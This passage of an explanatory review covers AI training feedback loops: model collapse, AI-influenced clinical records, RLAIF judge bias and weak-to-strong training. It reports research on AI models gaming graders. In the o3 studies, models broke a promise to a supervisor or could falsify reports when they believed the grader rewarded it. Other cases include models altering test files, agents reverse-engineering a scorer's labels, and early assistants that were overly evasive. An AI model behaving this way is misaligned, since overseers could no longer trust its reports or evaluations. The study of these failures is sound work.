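They tested this on a set of small pictures, half of which showed dogs. Over 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of new labels, the share of pictures it called dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points. Its overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points because the dataset had grown tenfold.

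A second test, on photographs of people doing things such as cooking, went much worse. In the categories examined, women appeared in about 70% of the photographs, but the first model labelled 90% as showing women. After 16 rounds the figure had reached 97%. With *δ* at 20 points, the limit of 5*δ* is 100 points, so from the start the guarantee excluded no possible result.

The exaggeration comes from ambiguous cases. Suppose a certain faint shadow means pneumonia in one patient out of three, and nothing in the image distinguishes those patients from the rest. A model that always gives the more likely answer will write "no pneumonia" for all of them and be right 67% of the time. A successor trained on those labels would have no examples of pneumonia in this group. A model that wrote "pneumonia" for a random third of the patients would preserve the right proportion and so produce better training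 data, but it would be correct for only 56% of them.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

He and colleagues discarded the human text after the first round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that developers normally keep old data and add to them. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Error on the original stories rose from round to round when each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

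They also proved a version of this result for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. If each round's data replace the previous round's, every round adds the same amount of error. If the data accumulate, the new noise in round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the data, so it adds only 1/*i*² as much squared error as the first round, and the total never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error. In an intermediate case, the developer discards the old data but generates a larger synthetic set each time. Round *i* then adds 1/*i* as much error as the first round, and the total keeps growing, though slowly.

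| Model | Replace | Replace with ever larger synthetic sets | Accumulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4th | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 10th | 10.0 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100th | 100.0 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

In the last column, the hundredth model has a hundred times as much data as the first but still has a higher error. If all that data were real, its error would be about a hundredth of the first model's. Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data, and by that standard accumulation fails badly in this example.

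Much of the dispute is about what counts as model collapse. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. In one case, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One group called that collapse because the error had risen, and another disagreed because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues consider runaway failure unlikely because the original data remains available after a model is trained. But they expect models to lose rare cases, though they can't predict how many or how fast.

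Later work has not settled whether accumulating data prevents collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. For medicine, the most worrying evidence comes from Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own image experiments. With accumulated data, their face generator kept the main differences between people but stopped producing details such as glasses, and a small fracture is a comparable detail in a chest X-ray.

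Hospital records are still far from purely synthetic. AI generated 8.6% of 315,242 notes in a network of emergency departments that *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* studied in 2024 and 2025. Old records written by doctors protect a new model best when the disease and its treatment haven't changed since, and they can't help with a disease that appeared later.

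### Mixing, volume and filtering

He et al. tried three remedies on GPT-2 with 5,000 radiology reports: mixing real reports into each generation's training set, generating more synthetic reports, and filtering the reports before mixing them. The initial model, trained only on real reports, had a perplexity of about 5.4 on real text.

| Training data for each generation | Perplexity on real reports at generation 4 |
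| --- | --- |
| Synthetic only, 5,000 reports | 211.5 |
| Synthetic only, growing to 25,000 reports | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 8.2 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.1 |
| 50% real | 6.8 |
| 75% real | 6.2 |

By this measure, using 25% real data gave nearly all of the benefit. The team still recommends at least 50% to 75%, and some other results support that. With 25% real data, the model used only 43 different words in its reports, fewer than the 62 it used with none. It seems that the model still learned unusual wording from the real examples, but its word-choice settings kept that wording out of its reports. In a parallel test with synthetic X-ray images, the share that looked male rose from 53% to about 70% without real data. A mix with 50% real images brought the share back to 53%, but a mix with 25% did not reduce a drift in patients' apparent ages.

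More synthetic text appeared to make the results worse. This conflicts with the regression theory and with the results on children's stories, where larger synthetic sets slowed the decline. The apparent worsening may be noise, because the figure of 211.5 has a standard deviation of 209. With images, five times as much synthetic data improved quality by about 10%. Neither result suggests that more synthetic data can replace real records.

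The filter used a separate language model to measure how closely each report resembled the real ones. It kept the synthetic reports that were most typical of real text and, among the real reports, favoured the most unusual. This raised the vocabulary from 43 words to 93 without using more real data. But a filter that selects typical synthetic reports may also discard a correct description of a rare disease, so reports of rare cases have to be written by people. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the known remedies require a developer who controls the loop, knows which model generated the data or has correct labels. A hospital that has not tagged its AI-written notes may meet none of these conditions.

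### Whether a doctor's review breaks the loop

He and colleagues conclude that hospitals should require doctors to verify AI-written records. To measure how much correction the drafts needed, they had two physicians edit 100 discharge summaries until each was fit to use. The summaries covered 25 patients and four generations of the model, and the physicians did not know which generation had written which. In this test, "generation 1" was the model trained on real text.

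| Generation | Share of text changed | Share of AI text kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 56.8% | 59.1% |
| 2 | 65.4% | 47.7% |
| 3 and 4 | 87.6% | under 22% |

The first model in the experiment was already poor, whereas in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, a 2025 study of summaries of patients' hospital stays, editors changed less of the AI's text (31.5%) than of the physicians' (44.8%). More importantly, nobody in the experiment trained a model on the summaries that the two physicians had corrected. The experiment therefore shows that careful reviewers can recognise bad drafts, but not whether their corrections would stop the collapse.

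A simple calculation suggests what review could achieve. Let *f* be the share of real findings that the records mention. Suppose that each new model leaves out a share *o* of the findings it would have mentioned if it had learned its training records perfectly, and that doctors restore a share *c* of everything missing from its drafts. If the corrected drafts replace the old records, the share in the next generation is

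*f*′ = (1 − *o*)*f* + *c*[1 − (1 − *o*)*f*].

With *o* at 20% and complete records at the start, the results are:

| Omissions that doctors restore | Findings mentioned after four generations | Findings mentioned in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 41% | 0% |
| 20% | 63% | 56% |
| 50% | 84% | 83% |
| 90% | 98% | 98% |

Even weak review prevents total collapse, because doctors add some of their own knowledge in every round. But the records can still stabilize with many findings missing, depending on how many omissions the doctors notice.

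Omissions may be the hardest errors for doctors to notice. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI documentation tools, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but adds that omissions can be especially hard to find. Missed cancers were similarly hard to find for the mammogram reviewers in Strasbourg. Omissions were also the most common error in a trial of an AI that drafts clinic notes from recorded conversations (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). Physicians reported them in 18% of the 356 drafts they assessed. Across 960 notes with editing data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, and they left 15% of the notes unedited.

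Light editing can be reasonable, since two-thirds of the assessed drafts had no reported problems, but a doctor who starts from a draft may not end up with what she would have written herself. In *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six cancer specialists answered simulated patient messages unaided and then edited replies drafted by GPT-4. The specialists' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The kinds of content in the edited replies differed clearly from those in the specialists' own replies, but not detectably from those in the drafts.

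The doctors' own replies more often told patients to come in for an examination, urgently or otherwise, while the drafts contained more general education and advice on self-care. Some of that advice was probably useful, and a doctor's 34-word reply also leaves things out. But in 11 of 156 assessments, the doctors judged that a draft could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and in one that it could cause death, mostly because it misjudged how urgent the problem was. With the drafts, agreement between doctors on the content of replies rose from a kappa of 0.10 to 0.52. As with the tumour grades, a developer could mistake this rise for better labels, when part of it comes from the drafts influencing all the doctors. Chen and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have adopted the AI's assessment instead of using the draft to phrase their own.

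Doctors can also filter drafts by refusing to use them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots, clinicians seldom used AI-drafted replies and almost always edited those they did use. Adoption was higher in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a 2025 hospital study in which clinicians used the draft for 58% of messages. Those who kept more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of its words on average. Neither figure gives the restoration rate *c*, because a doctor who changes 14% of a reply may have added a missing warning or only softened the greeting.

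## Reinforcement learning from AI feedback

In the medical cases, an AI influenced a clinician, who then wrote or signed the record. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one language model, the judge, compares another model's answers, and its choices become the training labels with no person in between. The developer at least knows where these labels came from. Consistent mistakes by the judge are dangerous because reinforcement learning amplifies them, training the other model to produce more of whatever the judge overrates.

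### From two answers to a trained model

The procedure is the same as in RLHF, except that a second model, the judge, replaces the human rater. The judge compares two answers to the same prompt and selects the one that better fits a written principle. The developer fits a reward model to these choices and uses it to train the policy, the model that wrote the answers.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic were the first to try this procedure, in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted an assistant that was harmless without being evasive, so they wrote 16 principles for it. They began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The model criticised its answer against a randomly chosen principle and then rewrote it, four times per prompt. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers.

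This fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of answers for a judge to compare, again using a randomly chosen principle. One principle told the judge to pick the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The label was the probability the judge gave to each option, such as 70% and 30%, so close comparisons counted for less. The judge made 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, human workers made 135,296 for helpfulness, and a single reward model learned from both sets.

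Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Part of this advantage reflects a change in the workers' instructions. When Anthropic collected the human harmlessness labels, it asked workers to choose the more harmless answer, and they often chose refusals to engage. In the new tests, it told workers to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that dodged the question. Workers therefore judged the older models by a criterion that those models' training labels did not reflect.

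Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared AI and human feedback more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, using Google's PaLM 2 models. They trained some models on AI labels and others on human labels, and people then compared the results with a baseline model that had no reinforcement learning.

| | AI labels | Human labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries: preferred to the baseline | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the baseline | 63% | 64% |
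| Harmless dialogue: answers rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant. Human evaluators ranked the answers, so these figures don't just measure the judge's agreement with itself.

Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model. The judge rated each answer from 1 to 10, and the score was the average of the ten ratings weighted by the probability *P*(*i*) that the judge gave to each:

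*s* = 1 × *P*(1) + 2 × *P*(2) + … + 10 × *P*(10).

Direct scoring avoids a weakness of the usual method, in which the reward model learns from the policy's early answers and becomes less reliable as the policy changes. People preferred the trained model's summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time. In the dialogue test, the judge and the untrained policy were the same model, and people still preferred the trained version 66% of the time, which suggests that a model can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can write one.

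### How developers use AI graders now

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how AI judges went from supplying cheap preference labels to evaluating finished models and grading answers against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular task. A program can check the answers to many coding and mathematics problems, and rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks where no program can. According to *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), much of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, now relies on two methods, AI judges and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

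People are still involved in the process. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes post-training that aims at the values in a published constitution descended from the 16 principles. The company also pays crowd workers to choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack the models with adversarial prompts. If those workers consult an AI while they choose, some of the remaining human labels are also AI-influenced.

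### The clinical counterpart

Most parts of the procedure have a counterpart in the hospital.

| RLAIF | Clinic |
| --- | --- |
| AI judge | Clinician who has seen an AI's answer |
| Preference between two answers | Recorded diagnosis |
| Written principles | Diagnostic criteria |
| Reward model | Next diagnostic model |
| Policy | None |

The principles are fairly similar to clinical criteria. A principle for choosing the "less harmful" answer leaves the judge to decide what counts as harm, much as the Gleason system leaves a pathologist to decide how much of a tumour is pattern 4. In both cases, the next model learns the rule as the judge or pathologist applied it.

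The AI judge is less like the clinician because it openly replaces the human labeler, while a diagnosis that a radiologist copied from an AI looks the same in the record as one she reached alone. A developer who stops trusting a judge can delete its labels and have another model redo them in days, but a hospital can't remove the AI's influence from last year's reports because nobody knows which ones it changed. The developer loses this advantage once a reward model has learned from AI and human labels together, because its score for an answer no longer shows which kind of label it is based on.

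The policy writes the answers that the judge will see next, so it can move towards the judge's mistakes. It has no clinical counterpart because a diagnostic model does not control the cases it sees. If the model wrongly treats a faint shadow as harmless, the next patient's X-ray will not contain more faint shadows as a result.

### A judge that prefers confident answers

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 pairs of answers. In 125 of them, the correct answer is hesitant and the wrong one is confident. Two judges each make 100 mistakes. The first judge's mistakes are scattered at random over all the pairs. The second judge's mistakes all fall in those 125 pairs, where it chooses the confident answer 80% of the time. Both judges are correct on 90% of the pairs, so the developer can't use accuracy to choose between them.

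More data helps only with the first judge, whose mistakes are random. If the developer takes the majority of five separate judgements on similar pairs, most of those mistakes cancel and under 1% of the verdicts are wrong. The second judge is usually wrong on pairs where the wrong answer is the confident one, so taking the majority raises its error rate on them from 80% to 94%. Additional labels on these pairs strengthen the reward model's preference for the wrong answer.

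The effect on the policy is larger still. Under the formula that links preferences to scores, the hesitant answer scores ln 9 (about 2.2) points higher than the confident one with the first judge's labels, and ln 4 (about 1.4) points lower with the second judge's. Training that reaches its optimum multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by e^(*d*/*β*), where *d* is the difference in score and *β* is the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. The table shows the result for a policy that initially gives the confident wrong answer to 20% of these questions.

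| Penalty | Confident wrong answers, first judge | Confident wrong answers, second judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 20% | 20% |
| *β* = 1 | 2.7% | 50% |
| *β* = 0.5 | 0.3% | 80% |
| *β* = 0.25 | under 0.01% | 98% |

A diagnostic model that copied the second judge perfectly would keep making the same mistakes 10% of the time, but the policy ends up answering almost every question of this kind wrongly. By then, about 97% of the pairs it writes for these questions contain two confident wrong answers, so even a better judge would rarely have a correct answer to choose.

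The results of Lee and colleagues fit the idea that training tolerates random errors. Their smallest judge agreed with human preferences on only 62.7% of summaries, against 78% for the largest. Yet people preferred the model trained with the smallest judge's feedback to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the model trained with the largest judge's feedback. Small judges are especially prone to position bias, a tendency to favour the answer in a particular position. This bias is consistent but unrelated to the answers' content. The researchers had the judge compare each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so preferences based only on position cancelled out. This does not remove a preference for confidence, because the judge can favour the confident answer in both orders.

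Human raters make consistent mistakes too. Workers rewarded evasive answers often enough that the assistants trained on their labels became evasive, and persuasive answers can also mislead raters. But people in a large group of raters have different habits, some of which cancel out, while a single AI judge applies the same habits to every comparison.

### Searching for the judge's mistakes

The 1,000 pairs in the example come from the policy before training, so they can't reveal mistakes that the judge would make only on answers the policy has not yet learned to write. Suppose one answer in 100 contains a flaw that the judge mistakes for a strength. In a group of eight answers, as in Kim and Choi's GRPO experiments, the chance that at least one has the flaw is about 8%. When a group includes a flawed answer, the judge scores it above the others, and training makes the flaw more common in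 later groups. The policy may also come across stronger versions of the flaw. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the policy representing the flaw as a flaw.

This selection also distinguishes RLAIF from the report generators that collapsed after training on their own text. Those models drifted towards what was already typical, whereas an RLAIF policy can move towards answers that were once very rare, provided the judge rates them highly.

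Something like this happened in the first experiments, where Bai and colleagues found that too much training made their assistant overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, or made it add stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Such a sentence may well look kind to a judge that compares only two answers at a time. It becomes absurd when it appears in most replies, but no single comparison shows that repetition.

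They reduced the problem in several ways. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and they found that drawing on all 16 principles made the scores more robust than using one. When the judge model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, it gave its choice a probability near 100% in almost every case, so they limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. A 99% preference corresponds to a gap of 4.6 points between the two answers' scores in the reward model, and a 60% preference to a gap of only 0.4. The limit therefore greatly reduces the damage from a mistaken verdict, but the reward model also learns less from a correct one. None of these measures removes a preference that the judge shows under every principle.

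### Models that side with their grader

The policy discussed so far follows rewards without needing to represent where they come from. A capable model may also learn that something grades its work, and form beliefs about what that grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on such beliefs. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that acts to satisfy its grader and one that acts to do what its developer intends behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

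To test whether a model sides with the grader or with users, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed each preferred. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader favours one way of writing code and users favour another. A second copy was trained on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy then writes code the way its documents say the grader prefers, the model is siding with the grader. The documents had to give users a conflicting preference because a model that learns only what the grader likes might reasonably infer that users like it too.

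They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When two of the other authorities disagreed, the models' preference between them changed much less during training, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to the documents.

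A further test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could then finish its coding task only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each condition, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on whether it believed honesty would score well. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

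This makes a judge's bias more dangerous. The policy in the worked example had to produce confident wrong answers by chance and be rewarded for them before it learned to give them. The o3 versions changed their behaviour after training on documents that described what the grader scored highly, without being rewarded for acting on that information. A model with that tendency could exploit a weakness in its judge as soon as it inferred the weakness.

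The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The grader in the documents was an automated code grader, so extending the result to AI judges of helpfulness is an inference. Training that rewards cheating does seem to strengthen the shift towards the grader's preferred style. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models that learned to pass coding tests by altering the test files. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one of them, gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in the other, Kimi K2.5.

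Medical models also learn the wrong thing from correct labels. Højmark and colleagues mention a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise the hospital an X-ray came from rather than signs of the disease. That shortcut relied on a fixed feature of the images, so a researcher could expose it by testing the classifier at another hospital. Testing may not expose a reward-seeking model, because it may behave well whenever it recognises a test.

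### Traits hidden in neutral data

A judge can also pass on traits it wasn't asked to assess. The idea comes from experiments with teacher models in *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025). The researchers instructed a model to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on those numbers, then named owls as its favourite animal much more often. Harmful tendencies also passed between models through numbers and through written reasoning that the researchers had filtered to keep only correct and harmless examples. Neither the researchers nor the AI classifiers they tried could reliably find the trait in the data.

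The effect appeared only when both models started from the same trained network, or base model, so the numbers seem to carry patterns that affect only closely related models. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student starts from the same network as its teacher, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves it towards the teacher.

An AI judge influences the policy only through its preferences, a much narrower channel than writing the training text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found that preferences alone can be enough to pass on a trait. They had a neutral model write several number sequences for each prompt, then scored each sequence by how much more probable it was for a judge told to love cats than for the same judge without that instruction. Training the neutral model to prefer the highest-scoring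 sequence to the lowest increased its liking for cats, and reversing the labels reduced it. A second round strengthened the effect in some cases, although results varied between animals.

Ordinary judges do not work by subtracting a neutral version of themselves, and according to Kim and Choi, this subtraction removes at least 96% of what would otherwise drive the training. They therefore used the judge's full score in a standard GRPO setup, with models of 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. The trait reached the policy in 17 of 48 combinations of model, animal and type of text. Part of the mechanism was that when the policy wrote invented words, the judges gave higher scores to words that shared letters with their animal's name. The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animal names by about 7%, and the policy's choice of animal often hardly changed. The researchers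 detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. In a further set of experiments, however, judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers passed undesirable tendencies into the policy's replies.

It is uncertain how much this matters in commercial training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the original effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. The effect appeared most reliably in models fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service, where this explanation is hard to test because OpenAI doesn't disclose the method it uses. The risk should be greatest when a model judges its own successor, as in the dialogue test by Lee and colleagues. This arrangement is convenient for any developer whose best available judge is its own latest model. AI judges also tend to favour answers that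 resemble their own, which adds to the risk.

Clinical labels offer no clear parallel, because a preference between two lists of numbers contains no visible mistake for anyone to correct. A successor that learns "no pneumonia" from its predecessor's mistake has learned something false about pneumonia, and a radiologist who looked at the scan could see the error.

### When the AI is the better rater

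Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Their best AI judge agreed with human preferences on 78% of summaries, while human raters agree with each other on 73% to 77%. This comparison slightly overstates the judge's performance, because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the human rater had been confident. But hurried workers paid by the comparison are an imperfect standard, and in the harmlessness test people preferred the results from AI labels to those from human labels.

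Labels from an AI judge are also much easier to correct than human labels. If human labels reward evasiveness, a developer has to pay people to compare the answers again under new instructions. With an AI judge, the developer can edit a principle and relabel the whole dataset.

Developers can also test a judge in ways that are impossible with a clinician. To measure the effect of an AI's marks on radiologists, Taib and colleagues had to wait six weeks between readings, and they still could not rule out other changes in their readers. A developer can show a judge hesitant and confident versions of the same answer and count how often the verdict changes, because the judge has no memory of the first version when it reads the second. In the worked example, this test would expose the second judge within an afternoon. Developers can even examine the activity inside a judge's network. *Opening LLM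 Judges* (2026) identifies patterns of this activity, called internal directions, that correspond to a judge's biases towards position and length, and uses them to switch the biases off. The paper acknowledges that the same technique could strengthen a bias.

These experiments work only for biases that someone has thought to look for. To find others, the developer needs labels from another source. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares the textbook's title, treats the judge as a biased stand-in for human preference. It reports methods that combine many AI labels with a few good human ones and can, under stated assumptions, recover what people prefer. If careful raters checked 200 of the 1,000 pairs in the example, they would find about 20 mistakes by each judge. The second judge's mistakes would all favour the confident answer, a pattern that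 is not visible in the overall accuracy figure.

Lee and colleagues urge extreme caution in medicine, law and employment, where they regard trained human experts as the gold standard. Their advice depends on experts reaching their judgements without the AI. In the mammography and tumour-cell experiments, even very experienced experts moved towards the AI's answer after seeing it.

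## Weak-to-strong training

An AI judge can replace human raters as long as it can tell a good answer from a bad one. But people may in future have to supervise models whose work they can't reliably judge. Weak-to-strong training imitates this by having a small, less capable model label data for a larger one. The small model never sees the larger one's answers, so its mistakes don't come from those answers. By contrast, a clinician who reads a scan with an AI's mark on it may make fewer mistakes, but more of them come from the AI. Weak-to-strong experiments help show which of these two kinds of supervisor teaches a new model more.

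### Three training runs

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in its initial training as the smallest. For each task they did three things:

1. They fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on true labels and had it label new examples.
2. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones.
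3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on true labels, to estimate the best the student could do. This is the ceiling.

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Performance gap recovered is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would have with true labels. In one experiment in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization", AlexNet, an old image classifier that named 56.6% of pictures correctly, supervised two newer networks by labelling pictures for them.

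| Student | Accuracy with AlexNet's labels | Accuracy with true labels | PGR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

For the second student, PGR is (64.2 − 56.6)/(74.9 − 56.6) = 0.42. It was more accurate than the first student but recovered a smaller share of its gap, because that gap was larger. PGR also requires true labels, so nobody can calculate it for the tasks that motivate the research, where people don't know the right answers.

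The main experiments used language models, and the results varied greatly by task.

| Task | Gap recovered from weak labels alone | What helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | An added "confidence loss" |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps in size | A chain of intermediate models |
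| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Training first on the text of the answers, without the preferences |

The last task, predicting preferences, matters most for alignment because reward models do this in RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on models much more capable than people unless researchers found better methods.

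The confidence loss had the most striking effect. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It trains the student on a mixture of the weak label and the student's own verdict:

target = (1 − *α*) × weak label + *α* × student's verdict.

The verdict is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and *α* rises to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a 30% chance and the student's verdict is yes. The target is then 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training pushes the student towards "yes" even though the supervisor's label gave "no" a 70% chance.

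This helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor. If it is confidently wrong, the method strengthens the mistake. The PANDA teams took a similar risk when they dropped the grades that differed from their models' predictions. Burns and colleagues' version also relied on "yes" and "no" being equally common. They got poor results from confidence losses on very unbalanced data, such as a screening programme produces.

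### Which mistakes a student learns

A student model can outperform its supervisor partly because of what it learned earlier. A large model's initial training has usually included something like the task, so the weak labels may only need to indicate which task the developer intends.

It also helps if the supervisor's mistakes are random. As in the example of the two AI judges, random mistakes largely cancel out over many similar questions, but if the supervisor gets every long question wrong, the student can learn to do the same.

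Burns and colleagues tested this on science questions. They built a supervisor from a subset of the internal features available to the student, so the student could copy it exactly. The student barely improved on it. When they instead trained the student on equally accurate labels, made by flipping true labels at random, it became much more accurate than those labels. In an extreme version of the test, on language tasks, they added the supervisor's answer to the text of each question. Average PGR fell to 0.2%, or about 5% with the confidence loss.

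Burns and colleagues found that when the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. The student seems to have learned the task first and the supervisor's mistakes later. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) proved in *From Linear to Nonlinear* that simple networks with plenty of data can behave this way. Stopping training at the best moment raised PGR by about 15 points on the language questions and 5 on the preferences, but Burns and colleagues needed true labels to find that moment.

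Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones. This is encouraging but may not hold when the supervisors are people. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, and could learn to do that instead of giving the best answer. The students may also have read human answers to similar questions in their initial training, which would make the task artificially easy. The image experiment avoids this problem because its students had learned from unlabelled pictures, and they still recovered roughly half of the gap.

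Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, put the point about error types into a formula. They split a supervisor's average squared error into a part that the student can reproduce and a part that it can't. For a simple class of students,

student's error = *A* + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can reproduce,

where *A* is the error the student would make even with true labels. In one of their examples, supervisors with the same average error of 5 leave the student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. This happens if, say, *A* is 2 and the student can reproduce 1 unit of the error in the first case and 4 in the second. The theory covers only students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, and the experiments use artificial data. The principle fits what Burns and colleagues saw in language models, where equally accurate labels gave widely different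 results depending on which ones were wrong.

Systematic bias is common in practice. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that both the supervisor and the unlabelled data often carry misleading patterns linked to demographics or data collection, as with the pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise hospitals. As a remedy, it proposes retraining the student on the examples where the student is most confident.

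### What has changed since 2023

One newer approach uses only the weak labels that are probably right. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a supervisor's internal activity whether the supervisor's answer was correct. They trained it on one set of questions with known answers, then used it to select weak labels on other sets. The table shows the results for a 13-billion-parameter student whose supervisor was right 43.1% of the time.

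| Student's training | Accuracy | PGR | Gap recovered, measured from the untrained student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.8% | 81% | 0% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 83% | 12% |
| Trusted weak labels | 80.9% | 99% | 96% |
| True labels | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |

The trusted labels were almost as useful as true ones. On these general-knowledge questions, they gave significantly worse results in only two of the eight supervisor-student pairings and significantly better results in one. The table also shows a weakness of PGR, which would be 81% for this student before it had learned anything from its supervisor. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this by measuring from the untrained student's performance. In the earlier chess experiments, some students with very weak supervisors ended up worse than the same models without fine-tuning.

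Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used each trained student to supervise the next, and the gains compounded. This is a label feedback loop, yet the models improved, whereas the intensive-care model got worse. One likely reason is that the filter had learned from answers from outside the loop. The filter became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Burns and colleagues had tried a similar chain without a filter. Their chain helped with chess, but only slightly with language questions and not at all with preferences.

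The largest reported improvement on preferences came from AI agents, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. One method, which scored 0.93, identified a pattern of activity inside the student that behaved like a judgement of truth, and gave more weight to weak labels that agreed with it. Like the confidence loss, this method depends on the student's own knowledge.

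The 0.97 probably overstates the progress. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could choose whatever happened to suit the test set. Some changed one prediction at a time and used the score to work out the true label. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team disqualified entries when it detected cheating. Tests on new tasks are better evidence. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still about twice the human-tuned result. But when the team tried one of the agents' methods on preferences with Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

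### Measuring shared mistakes

If a student mostly learns from what its supervisor gets right and it doesn't, two models that make the same mistakes should have little to teach each other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It shows how much more often two models give the same answer than two unrelated models of the same accuracy would. It has the same form as the kappa that pathologists use:

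CAPA = (*C*ₒ − *C*ₑ)/(1 − *C*ₑ).

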